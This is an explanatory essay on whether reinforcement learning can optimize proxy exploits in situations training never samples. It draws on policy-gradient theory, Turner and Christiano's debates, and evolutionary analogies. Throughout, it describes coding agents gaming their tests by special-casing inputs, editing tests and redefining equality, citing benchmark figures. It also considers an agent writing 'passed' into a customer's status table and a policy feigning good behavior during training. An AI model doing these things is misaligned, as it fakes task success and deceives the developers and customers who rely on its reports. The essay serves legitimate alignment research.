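# Can training optimize behavior in situations it never samples? The coverage argument about proxy exploits

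## What does training score, and what does it leave unscored?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies use it to turn language models into agents that write software, operate computers and solve mathematical problems. The scores cover only the tasks that developers run during training, but the finished system also encounters situations that training never included. The coverage argument holds that training therefore cannot have optimized behavior in those situations, so whatever the system does there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere, which researchers call generalization. Some people draw the stronger conclusion that the system will exploit a flaw in the score only in situations like the ones it trained on.

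Both claims depend on what exactly a training run scores. A coding agent makes a convenient example, because its score is so simple.

### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to fix bugs. Each task gives the model a copy of a software project with a bug and a written description of the problem. The model reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits its changes. Automated tests then run on the result, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds such tasks for Alibaba's models. The team takes a change that a project's maintainers have accepted on GitHub, separates the bug fix from the added tests, restores the project to its broken state, and uses the tests to score the model's work. A test script qualifies only if it fails on the broken project and passes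 on the repaired one.

The policy is the model's mapping from situations to action probabilities. For the coding agent, a situation is everything the model can currently see: the bug description, the files it has opened, and the output of the last command. An action is the next thing it writes, such as a command or a line of code. The policy might give probability 0.6 to opening the faulty module next and 0.1 to opening the test file. The model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in its neural network, determine all of these probabilities at once. An episode is one run of the policy on one task, from the bug description to the final reward.

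Training alternates between running episodes and adjusting parameters. Suppose the agent tries to fix the same bug eight times and three attempts pass. The usual set-up compares each attempt with the average. A gradient step then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the choices in the three passing attempts more probable and those in the five failing attempts less probable. A formula called the policy gradient gives the direction of the step. The adjusted policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

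The quantity that this procedure pushes up is the policy's average reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it in a form that shows what the score covers:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here π is the policy, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the visit count, the average number of times per episode that the policy takes a in s, with later steps discounted. If the policy never takes a in s, the count is zero and R(s, a) adds nothing to the sum, however large it is. Coverage is the everyday name for the same thing, the probability that training gives to a situation or to an action within it. A real training run has even less information than the formula, since it estimates the sum from the episodes it happens to run, though there can be many of them. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic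 used software to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the last stage of training alone, with tasks from thousands of different environments.

The model uses the same parameters in every situation, so a gradient step from training on a bug in a Python web server also slightly changes how the model handles a bug in a Java game. Behavior in a situation counts as directly optimized if the reward earned in that situation helped shape it, so that a different reward there would have produced different parameters. If the change came from training in other situations, it counts as generalization, even when the result looks just as polished.

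### Passing the tests and fixing the bug

The developer wants working software, but training uses a proxy reward: passing tests that measure something close to that. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people start aiming at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. Passing a test suite is good evidence that code works if a programmer wrote it to solve the problem, but much weaker evidence if the code comes from a process optimized over a million episodes to pass test suites.

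Suppose the task is to write a function, is_prime, that reports whether a number is prime, and the tests check it on 2, 7, 9 and 15. One solution looks for divisors. Another stores the expected answers for those four numbers and returns "prime" for everything else. Both earn a reward of 1, but the second will report that 21 is prime. The second solution is a proxy exploit, which is behavior that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended goal. Programmers call this kind special-casing the tests. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, gives two signs of it: constants in the code that match values in the tests, and chains of conditions keyed to the exact test inputs. It suggests changing a special-cased input slightly to see what the program does.

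Current models sometimes cheat when they cannot pass a test any other way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. For example, one altered test passes only if the code reports that 7 is not prime. GPT-5 passed 76% of such tasks when they came from real software projects, but only 2.9% when they came from short programming puzzles. Agents special-cased the tests, edited them, kept hidden counters so that the same call would return different answers, and redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. Because every task in this benchmark forces a choice between cheating and failing, the 76% is weak evidence of how often an agent cheats on ordinary work.

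In logs from actual training tasks, the Qwen Team found that one of its agents overfitted to visible tests in 30% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so on average overfitting was not helping, though the agent may have done it mainly on bugs it could not fix. The team also observed Goodhart's law over a longer run. When the tests were the only reward, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. When the team counted those passes as failures, performance fell sharply late in training.

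Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true goal hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ scores higher on the proxy and π scores higher on the true goal. For example, π could be an agent that properly fixes most bugs, and π′ an agent that special-cases every test. They prove that if all policies that choose actions probabilistically are allowed, every proxy is hackable unless the proxy or the true goal gives every policy the same value. So for practically any test suite, there is a pair of policies where the one that scores higher on the tests is worse by the developer's standards. The theorem doesn't show whether training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one, and it deliberately assumes nothing about the path training takes, which is the subject of the coverage argument.

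### Selection and control

People use "optimization" both for what training does to a policy and for what a policy does to the world. The alignment researcher Abram Demski separated these in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs a single choice. Failures along the way waste only time. A control process gets only one run. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and fins and follows a single path. Each adjustment affects the outcome and changes which adjustments are still possible afterwards.

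Gradient training is a kind of selection. The candidates are parameter settings, the feedback is the reward, and the developer cares about the final policy. The fit is a bit loose because training works on one policy at a time, using a noisy estimate of how to improve it to move to a close neighbor, rather than comparing many finished policies and choosing the best. Demski still counts this as selection because noisy feedback and small steps are common in search methods.

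The trained policy acts as a controller when it is deployed. A coding agent working in a customer's project has one project and one run, and if it deletes a file, the file is missing when it takes its next step. But a controller can use selection internally. A chess program can't take back a move during a game, but it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations. A coding agent can likewise draft three patches, work out how each would affect the tests, and submit the most promising one. Runtime optimization is this kind of search or planning, carried out by the trained policy while it acts.

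The distinction between selection and control matters for the coverage argument. Selection by gradient training can only use rewards from episodes that took place. A policy that plans can look for a high-scoring option in a project that no episode contained, and how well it does will depend on how well it predicts the consequences. So the policy may be optimizing even in situations where training did not optimize its behavior. Demski did not regard the line between selection and control as sharp, and suggested that it may separate ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system. For example, a learning algorithm looks like selection from the inside, but from the outside it looks more like control, because it has only one chance to produce an output that performs well in the world.

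### Three meanings of "unsampled"

There is no single answer to whether training can optimize behavior in situations it never samples, because a situation can be missing from training in different ways. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which situations occur in training. These probabilities depend on both the tasks developers supply and what the policy does. For example, an agent that never opens a project's revision history never sees its contents.

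An input can be typical of the training distribution even if it never came up in training. Suppose the developer has 50,000 suitable bugs and draws 20,000 of them at random for training. The agent never sees the other 30,000, but they came from the same projects and the same pipeline, and each was as likely to be drawn as the ones it trained on. Researchers call such inputs in-distribution, and in ordinary machine learning they expect good results on them.

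A policy that fails on at least 1% of the distribution has at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of completing 1,000 independent random tasks without a failure. A clean record on 1,000 fresh tasks is therefore strong evidence of a low failure rate across the distribution. Success on the training tasks is weaker evidence, because training chose the policy to fit them. The classical theorem that *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) takes as its starting point corrects for this by requiring more examples when the set of candidate rules is richer. If d measures that richness, roughly d/ε random examples, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, are enough to ensure with high probability that any rule that fits them all has an error rate below ε. Modern neural networks are so flexible that the theorem's bounds fall well short of explaining how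 well they perform, so in practice confidence comes from testing on held-out tasks.

"Good results" here means results that score well. If the agent earned its reward on the 20,000 bugs by special-casing tests, then by the same reasoning we should expect it to special-case the tests for bug 31,417 too.

A situation can also have zero or negligible probability under the training distribution. Suppose the agent trained only in isolated copies of open-source projects, and a company then gives it write access to a live customer database. More training tasks from the same source would never have included this situation. Such situations are usually called out-of-distribution, a term that *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) describes as shorthand for circumstances that the training data did not adequately cover. Coding agents are likely to meet such circumstances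 often. The Qwen Team observes that researchers rewrite tasks to suit automatic grading and discard those that are hard to grade this way, which leaves a systematic gap between training and real work.

The sampling argument doesn't apply to situations that training never samples, because training gives the same score to policies that differ only in those situations. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The training data fit the rule "say cat for cats" and the rule "say cat for cats if the pixel is red, and dog for cats if it is yellow" equally well. Similarly, if every project the coding agent trains on has a folder named "tests", a policy that always fixes bugs earns the same reward as one that fixes bugs when the folder is there and deletes the faulty function when it isn't.

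They also show when the classical guarantee fails. For each kind of event that makes up at least a share ε of the new distribution, its probability in training can be divided by its probability in the new setting, and ρ is the smallest of these ratios. The guarantee still holds with ερ in place of ε. If some kind of task makes up 10% of a company's work and 0.1% of training, then ρ is at most 0.01 and the guarantee requires at least a hundred times as many examples. When ρ is zero, no number of examples is enough for the guarantee to hold.

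A system with no guarantee of success outside its training distribution may still succeed there. Aaronson and colleagues chose the yellow pixel because nobody seriously expects it to confuse a practical system. Success outside the distribution requires some further assumption about what stays the same, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the job of out-of-distribution theory as making such assumptions explicit.

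Finally, an action can go untried even in a situation that training sampled many times. Suppose the agent attempted the is_prime task 1,000 times. In some attempts it looked for divisors and in others it special-cased the four numbers, but it never redefined "equal" to make every comparison true. That action would have earned a 1, but the run has no record of this because a reward scores only what the agent did. Supervised learning avoids this problem because each example comes with the correct answer, which corrects the model whatever it said.

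Language models rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero, so "untried" usually means improbable. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts have about a 99.9% chance of never including it. Not trying an action can also keep an agent from reaching the situations it leads to. For example, an agent that never searches the web for the original fix never reaches the page that has it. The set of untried actions also changes during training, so the Qwen Team kept inspecting its agent's episodes throughout, in case a stronger policy found shortcuts that were absent from the first review.

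## How does the argument run, and who has used it?

The coverage argument starts from the way a training run computes its updates:

1. A gradient step depends on the current policy and on the episodes it has just run, with their rewards. No other rewards enter the calculation.
2. So if no episode contains a certain situation, the reward available there cannot affect the parameters. With a different reward there, training would have produced exactly the same policy.
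3. So training does not select an exploit that would pay off only in that situation.

Step 3 is the weak version of the argument. Suppose the coding agent has access to a customer's live database, which its training never included, and writing "passed" in the database's status table turns the customer's dashboard green. Now imagine a second training run, identical down to the random numbers, except that the developer's scoring rules award a million points for writing "passed" in such a table. No episode contains a table like that, so the rule never applies and both runs produce the same agent. If the agent writes "passed" at the customer's site, the million points can't be the reason.

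The word "only" in step 3 matters because the weak version rules out selection only for exploits specific to situations training never sampled. Special-casing tests earns reward during training, so training can reinforce it directly, and the agent may then do it wherever it finds similar tests.

The strong version goes further and needs another premise:

4. Generalization from training will not produce exploits in that situation either.
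5. So proxy exploits stay within the training distribution.

Steps 1 to 3 don't support step 4. They apply just as well to bug 31,417, where a habit of special-casing tests would probably persist even though no episode contained that bug. The customer's database is much less similar to the training tasks than that bug is, as a defender of the strong version can point out, but the first three steps don't address how far a habit generalizes from one situation to another.

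Skills raise a further difficulty for step 4. Training never scored the agent's ability to write a correct query for this customer's database either, but the customer is paying for the agent because that ability will probably carry over. The strong version therefore needs a reason why skills would transfer and exploits wouldn't. There is such a reason for some exploits, since a trick that depends on a quirk of one grading script is useless where that script is absent. It's harder to find one for a broad habit, such as looking for whatever checks the agent's work and changing it.

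### Where a model's intelligence comes from

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument that might seem to supply the missing reason. He wanted to know how developers could be confident that an AI system would never fail catastrophically. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something new and performs poorly, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but works toward an unintended goal. He argued that a malign failure takes intelligence, and that gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training distribution. A part that does nothing on that distribution therefore cannot become intelligent. This means a malign failure must occur when machinery that also runs during training meets conditions that make it behave badly.

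This gave Christiano some hope for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers can examine a model on its training data, though not on every possible input. If the dangerous machinery has to be active on that data, they have a chance of finding it in time.

The LessWrong forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* turns Christiano's point into a stronger claim, the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". Suppose developers train a system on a loss function that correctly captures what they want. According to the conjecture, if the system then gets too far from its training distribution to behave as intended, it won't act intelligently either. The poster found this plausible but asked for counterexamples, such as an agent that fights for one army and, in unfamiliar surroundings, defects to another while keeping its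 fighting skills.

One reply, evidently from Christiano, begins "I definitely don't believe this!" The writer does think that a model's machinery must be at work during training and that in some sense it does the same thing after deployment. But the machinery may no longer be aimed at the same goal, or at any goal related to the loss function. As evidence, the writer cites experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, but notes that these used toy environments. Christiano had already corrected a similar reading in the comments on the 2018 essay, where a reader took him to assume that AI systems generalize poorly. He answered that he was claiming only that the intelligent parts of a model need to do something in training.

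So Christiano's argument limits where an agent's abilities can come from, but not what the agent will use them for. The coding agent needs training to become good at database queries, but once it is, it can write "passed" in a status table with one line. Another participant in the same discussion suggested how a model could keep its skills but stop behaving well. Any trained model relies on abstractions that may stop holding outside its training set, and the ones its good behavior depends on may fail before the ones its skills depend on.

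### What reward does to an agent

In his widely discussed essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner uses the coverage argument against the fear that agents trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The extreme case is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

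Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the press, such as those for recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may eventually learn that the button causes this strengthening. But if it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, no press has reinforced that motive, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

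Some well-known theorems seem to contradict this argument because they guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner concludes that they don't apply to agents in the real world. Value iteration, for example, estimates how much reward can be reached from each situation and repeatedly passes these estimates back to the situations that come before. If an extremely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the best policy is to set off and get it. The guarantee depends on the algorithm taking every situation into account, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Step 2 therefore applies to untried actions, since a reward that the agent never encounters can't lead it to seek that reward.

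Turner also rejects the common inference that because training favors policies that earn high reward, it will produce policies that pursue reward. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around. Training then selects equally for pursuing reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects. Saying that gradient descent "selects for" one of these doesn't explain which of them the network will end up computing. To explain that, Turner wants an account of which computations were active when the reward arrived and how the update changed them. Turner still uses selection arguments to identify possible failures, and then asks whether a plausible mechanism could produce them.

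Christiano disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well enough, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will come to favor the reward-seeking policy. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. The researchers Steven Byrnes and Richard Ngo thought an agent might settle on another goal before training got that far. In Byrnes's example, reward and task completion occur together in the first episodes, so the agent could come to want either one or both.

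I think Lukas Finnveden's comment in the same thread identifies the crux, which is how often reward and task completion differ in training. If they differ only when an agent seizes control of its reward, Finnveden finds it plausible that the agent never learns to pursue reward. But if small differences are constant, as they are when human raters score answers, the agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what will earn the highest rating. Byrnes replied that a slight advantage may not determine what the agent learns. For example, regularization, which penalizes some parameter settings, could favor a policy that scores a little lower.

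The coding agent is in Finnveden's second case. Suppose 3 of every 100 training tasks have a faulty test that rejects the correct fix. An agent that tries to satisfy the tests can pass these tasks, while one that tries to fix the bug properly will fail them. Because the faulty tasks are part of training, training directly favors the first agent, and the coverage argument doesn't apply. The reward also arrives just after the agent has worked out what the test will accept, which is the sort of mechanism Turner asks for.

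The choice of algorithm matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment to plan with. This excludes systems that optimize at runtime for high predicted reward.

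In December 2025 Turner withdrew one of the supporting arguments. Turner had assumed that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. Turner also pointed out that the 2022 essay was about agents that value reward for its own sake. Hard-coding the answers to a test is a different behavior, and Turner had not claimed in the essay that training would fail to produce it. So even if Turner is right about wireheading, the essay does not support the strong version for ordinary proxy exploits.

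### The evolutionary analogy

Turner's counterexample to the shortcut was evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing animals that try to maximize it. The point is much older than the debate about AI. In the 1980s many researchers explained human and animal behavior by showing how it maximized fitness, roughly success in passing on genes, under present conditions. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, objected that this gets the causes wrong. Natural selection built an organism's adaptations under past conditions, and the conditions the organism would later face could not influence them. Present selection pressures are therefore "causally irrelevant to the present design of organisms", though they will help to shape later generations. Apart from luck, an animal behaves adaptively today because the present resembles the past in the ways its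 adaptations depend on. They applied this even to conscious planning, which is supposed to deal with new situations, because planning relies on ways of classifying situations that evolved in old ones.

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives what is probably the best-known illustration. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. In rich countries today, the same taste leads them to chocolate and ice cream, although calories are plentiful and too many do harm. Overeating is too recent a problem for evolution to have changed the taste much. A person who deliberately set out to maximize their genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving, but people act on the taste they inherited, even where it no longer serves their fitness.

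The parallel with AI training is close as an account of causes. Fitness corresponds to reward, ancestral environments to the training distribution, and a shop full of cheap chocolate to an unsampled situation. The point about later generations also carries over. If a developer notices an exploit after deployment and adds the situation to training, that will shape the next model, but it can't explain why the current model has the exploit.

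The example also counts against the strong version. Selection never scored anyone's behavior in a chocolate shop, yet people there want chocolate, make plans to get it and usually succeed. Strictly speaking, this resembles goal misgeneralization more than a proxy exploit, because eating too much chocolate doesn't raise fitness, which is what selection scored. But it is still competent behavior toward the wrong goal in a setting that selection never covered.

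The analogy is much weaker as evidence about which goals AI training will produce, because gradient descent preserves learning that evolution loses. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a generation of animals that collectively perform billions of steps of learning over their lives. When they die, that learning is lost, and differences in reproductive success slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation. A gradient step changes the network that produces the behavior, and the next step builds on that change.

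The blogger peralice (2026) makes a related criticism in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*. Evolution selects inherited traits and never sets the connections in an adult's brain, whereas a training run sets the AI system's parameters directly. It may be impossible to write a genome that reliably gives every adult a goal as abstract as maximizing genetic fitness. If so, evolution's failure to produce that goal is little evidence about a process that adjusts the "brain" itself. The comparison would be fairer if developers tried to specify an AI's goals through its architecture and training settings alone, which nobody does. Researchers can also study how trained systems generalize now, and peralice thinks even poor evidence of this kind outweighs the analogy, just as reports from a current war are a better guide to its casualties than the average for all wars.

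These criticisms seem right to me, but they don't affect the weak version, because steps 1 to 3 describe how gradient training works without referring to evolution. A commenter on peralice's essay similarly argues that a low loss doesn't show how a network achieves it, so we can't infer much about the network's behavior outside training without further study, and that evolution is one example of this. Peralice accepts a related, modest conclusion that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from the criterion it was selected on.

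### Reassurance and alarm

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the weak version. Turner used it to reassure, arguing that training won't have taught agents to want to take over their reward signal, because they won't have explored doing so. Alex Mallen, who models training as selection among patterns of computation in a network, offered a broader reassurance in December 2025. He pointed out that selection pressures on behavior apply only to a limited distribution of inputs and outputs. This distribution includes evaluation and deployment as well as training, since developers also test their systems and withdraw or change those that behave badly. Competition favors systems that act coherently within this distribution, but it doesn't require developers to build systems that act coherently everywhere. The most worrying of the classic stories about AI takeover depend on systems that do.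 Mallen presented this as a hypothesis to explore in later work.

Others see the same lack of pressure as a danger, because if training can't reward an exploit in some situation, it can't penalize one there either. Christiano's reply to the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture" fits this view, since it describes capable machinery whose goal outside training nobody has checked. In the discussion of Turner's essay, a participant who had co-written an earlier paper on learned optimization connected the point to deception. A policy that has its own goal and understands how training works can behave well during training to serve that goal. The rewards will then reinforce the policy as it is, and none of them depends on what it would do after training.

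Writers have used evolution as a warning in the same way. One example, which Peralice criticizes, is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They point out that people care about friendship, love and children, while hardly anyone cares about genetic fitness as such.

Someone could also be alarmed for the opposite reason. In a later comment on the 2022 essay, Turner describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, seemed to argue that trained policies will by default maximize reward outside their training distribution. Another commenter suspected a misunderstanding and thought Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a high-reward policy. On Turner's reading, Bengio's fear depends on the prediction that agents will pursue reward itself in new situations. The weak version neither supports that prediction nor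 rules it out.

Each side therefore adds an assumption about what an agent does where training exerted no pressure. The reassuring assumption is most plausible for elaborate exploits. An agent is unlikely to perform the 300 precise actions that trigger a glitch if it has never practiced them and can't work them out. The assumption is least plausible for simple exploits that use ordinary skills, such as writing "passed" in a table.

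One way to avoid relying on either assumption is to stop the system when it encounters something unlike its training. A participant in the discussion of the conjecture proposed this for a factory robot. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct what the robot sees in training. If the robot chases a dropped part through the emergency exit, the network will reconstruct the sky and the buildings outside poorly, and a simpler controller will stop the robot. Another participant replied with a less obvious case, in which the factory installs a new machine with some AI of its own. The robot has never worked alongside another AI, but the new machine may look enough like the old equipment for the network to reconstruct it well, so the robot would carry on in a situation its training never covered.

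## Does the mathematics of policy gradients support it?

The coverage argument starts from the premise that a gradient step depends only on the current policy, the episodes it has just run and the rewards in them. The formula for the step bears this out. For a policy π with parameters θ, the policy gradient is

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

J(θ) is the policy's average reward per episode, and ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises it fastest. E is an average over situations s and actions a, weighted by how often the current policy produces them. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more probable in situation s. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward the policy gets on average by taking a in s than by choosing its action there as usual. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.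 If γ is 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before.

Training estimates this average from episodes. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani, 2021) uses REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm. For every step of an episode, REINFORCE multiplies ∇ log π(a|s) by the reward that came afterwards. It then adds up the products and moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction. The sum has no term for a situation that didn't occur in the episode.

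### A policy that is a lookup table

What a missing term does to behavior depends on how the policy stores its behavior. The simplest case is a lookup table, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze in detail. The table has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for every action in every situation. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing exp(θ(s, a)) by the sum of the same expression over all actions available in s. The gradient for one entry is then

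∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

The new symbol, d(s), is the visitation of s, meaning the discounted share of time the policy spends there. Suppose the coding agent spends 2% of its time looking at a failed test, opens the test file 10% of those times, and gains 0.3 in expected reward by doing so. With γ at 0.99, the gradient for that entry is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.01 = 0.06. If the agent opened the file only once in a million times, the gradient would be 0.0000006. If it never saw a failed test, d(s) would be zero and so would the gradient, however large the action's advantage. Visitation times probability, divided by 1 − γ, is the visit count F(s, a) from the formula for average reward, so each entry moves in proportion to how often the policy makes that choice and to the choice's advantage.

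The strong version of the coverage argument is therefore very nearly true for a lookup table. Training doesn't change the entries for an unvisited situation, so an exploit learned in one situation can't spread to another. The agent will exploit a flaw in an unvisited situation only if the starting policy already did.

A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so d(s) is exactly zero only when no sequence of actions leads from the training tasks to s. An agent trained in isolated copies of projects had no way to reach the live customer database, so d(s) is zero there. The agent could have searched for a web page with the original fix, so d(s) is above zero for that page. The exact gradient for what to do on the page may be tiny but nonzero, yet the estimate from a run whose episodes never reach the page will be zero.

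*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains one way that practical algorithms depart from the formula. Popular methods such as PPO collect steps from many episodes and sample them uniformly, without giving later steps the lower weight that the formula requires. For a softmax table, the update is still visitation times probability times advantage, although visitation is now undiscounted, so a situation that is never visited still gets no update. Wang and colleagues prove that a lookup table trained this way converges to the highest achievable reward, but they assume that every situation has some chance of starting an episode, which amounts to assuming full coverage.

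### What a small gradient guarantees

Training slows to a halt when the gradient gets small. This could mean that the policy is close to the best possible one, or that the better options are in situations it doesn't visit. Agarwal and colleagues separate the two cases with the distribution mismatch coefficient. For each situation, the share of time an optimal policy would spend there is divided by the share that training gives it, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It resembles the inverse of the ratio ρ from the sampling guarantee, with an optimal policy's visits in place of the new distribution.

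Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, points out that the coefficient is asymmetric. It is finite if training gives some probability to every situation the optimal policy visits, and infinite if training leaves out even one. Extra situations in training only dilute the rest. If training spreads its time evenly over N situations, including all those the optimal policy visits, the coefficient is at most N.

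Lemma 4.1 of Agarwal and colleagues connects the coefficient to the gradient, for a table that stores the action probabilities directly:

V* − V(π) ≤ D · G

The left side of the inequality is the shortfall, the difference between the highest achievable average reward V* and the current policy's reward V(π). D is the mismatch coefficient, calculated with the current policy's visits, and G is the largest gain that the gradient predicts for any change to the table. To prove the inequality, take the best available advantage in each situation. The shortfall is at most the sum of these advantages weighted by the optimal policy's visits, and G is their sum weighted by the current policy's visits. Each weight in the first sum is at most D times its counterpart in the second, so the shortfall is at most D times G.

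Suppose G has fallen to 0.001. If D is 10, the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible reward. If D is a million, the lemma only limits the shortfall to 1,000, which is no guarantee when the maximum reward is 1. So a small gradient implies near-optimal behavior only if training visits the situations that an optimal policy would visit. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of updates that training needs for this kind of table, and their bound grows with the square of the mismatch coefficient. For softmax tables, they prove that training eventually converges to the best policy if episodes can start in every situation, but leave open whether it does otherwise.

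Developers have some control over the coefficient because they choose where episodes start. If 1% of episodes begin with a half-finished repair, the agent practices finishing repairs even if it would never get that far by itself.

"Optimal" here means optimal by the proxy reward. When the reward is passing a test suite, the optimal policy may well be one that tampers with the tests, and the lemma applies to that policy just as it does to one that repairs the code honestly. If the highest-reward exploit is in situations that training doesn't visit, training can converge without finding it.

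This can happen even when the agent can reach a situation. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with a chain of H + 2 situations. Take H = 600. The agent starts at one end. In each of the 600 situations in the middle, one of its four actions moves it a step forward and the other three move it a step back. It earns reward only at the far end, where it collects 1 point per step from then on, with γ set to 600/601. Suppose the policy tries every action regularly but steps forward slightly less than a quarter of the time. It then steps back about three times as often as it steps forward, so it almost never gets near the far end.

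Their Proposition 4.1 bounds the size of the gradient at (1/3)^150, or about 3 × 10^−72, while the policy falls short of the best possible discounted reward by at least 75 points. The best policy earns about 220, and this one earns almost nothing. The bound on the gradient applies only to long chains, starting at around H = 560. The mismatch coefficient for such a policy is on the order of 4^600 or more, so this is consistent with the lemma. These figures are for the exact gradient. A run that estimates the gradient from episodes will get zero until one of them reaches the end of the chain.

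The chain is a formal counterpart of an exploit that takes hundreds of precise actions to trigger. It supports the reassuring reading of the coverage argument for such exploits, with two limits. First, the difficulty comes from following the gradient, not from the problem itself. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms built for exploration solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Second, the result depends on the starting policy. An agent that already steps forward 90% of the time will reach the end in about 750 steps and start collecting reward. A language model begins reinforcement learning with many skills, so for some exploits it may be more like this agent. Researchers have tested this possibility experimentally.

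### One set of weights for two situations

Unlike a lookup table, a language model shares its parameters across all situations. Even the simplest example of such sharing refutes the strong version of the coverage argument.

Suppose a policy faces one decision, to exploit or not, in two situations, A and B. For the coding agent, A could be a Python project and B a Java project, each with an editable test file. The policy's probability of exploiting in situation s is σ(w·φ(s)), where φ(s) describes the situation with two numbers and w holds two trainable weights. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Let φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0.8, 0.6), so the two descriptions overlap but differ. Training starts from w = (0, 0), samples only A, and gives a reward of 1 for exploiting and 0 otherwise.

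The average reward in A is the probability of exploiting, σ(w·φ(A)). Its gradient is σ · (1 − σ) · φ(A), which at the start is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.25, 0). One step with a learning rate of 4 gives w = (1, 0). This raises the exploit probability from 0.50 to σ(1) = 0.73 in A and from 0.50 to σ(0.8) = 0.69 in B, which training never sampled.

The reward in B doesn't appear in this calculation, so the probability would still be 0.69 if that reward were 1, 0 or minus a million. The table compares this with other ways of training for one step, all with a learning rate of 4.

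| Situations in training | Reward for the exploit | Weights after one step | Exploit probability in A | Exploit probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 in A, 1 in B | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| A only | 1 in A, −1 in B | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| A only | −1 in A, 1 in B | (−1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| A and B equally | 1 in A, −1 in B | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the last row, training has begun to separate the two situations, using the second weight to lower the probability of the exploit in B while raising it in A. The policy could always distinguish them, but training on A alone never changes the second weight, because the second number in φ(A) is zero. More training on A alone therefore keeps raising the probability of the exploit in B. By the time the policy exploits in A 99% of the time, it does so in B about 98% of the time.

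Comparing the first two rows gives a counterfactual test for direct optimization. The test reruns training with the same random numbers and changes only the reward in one situation. Training directly optimized behavior in that situation if at least one such change leads to different final parameters. Otherwise, the policy's behavior there comes from its starting point and from generalization. A single change that makes no difference doesn't rule out direct optimization, because some changes cancel out. For example, adding 5 points to the reward for both actions in A doesn't change the advantage of either action.

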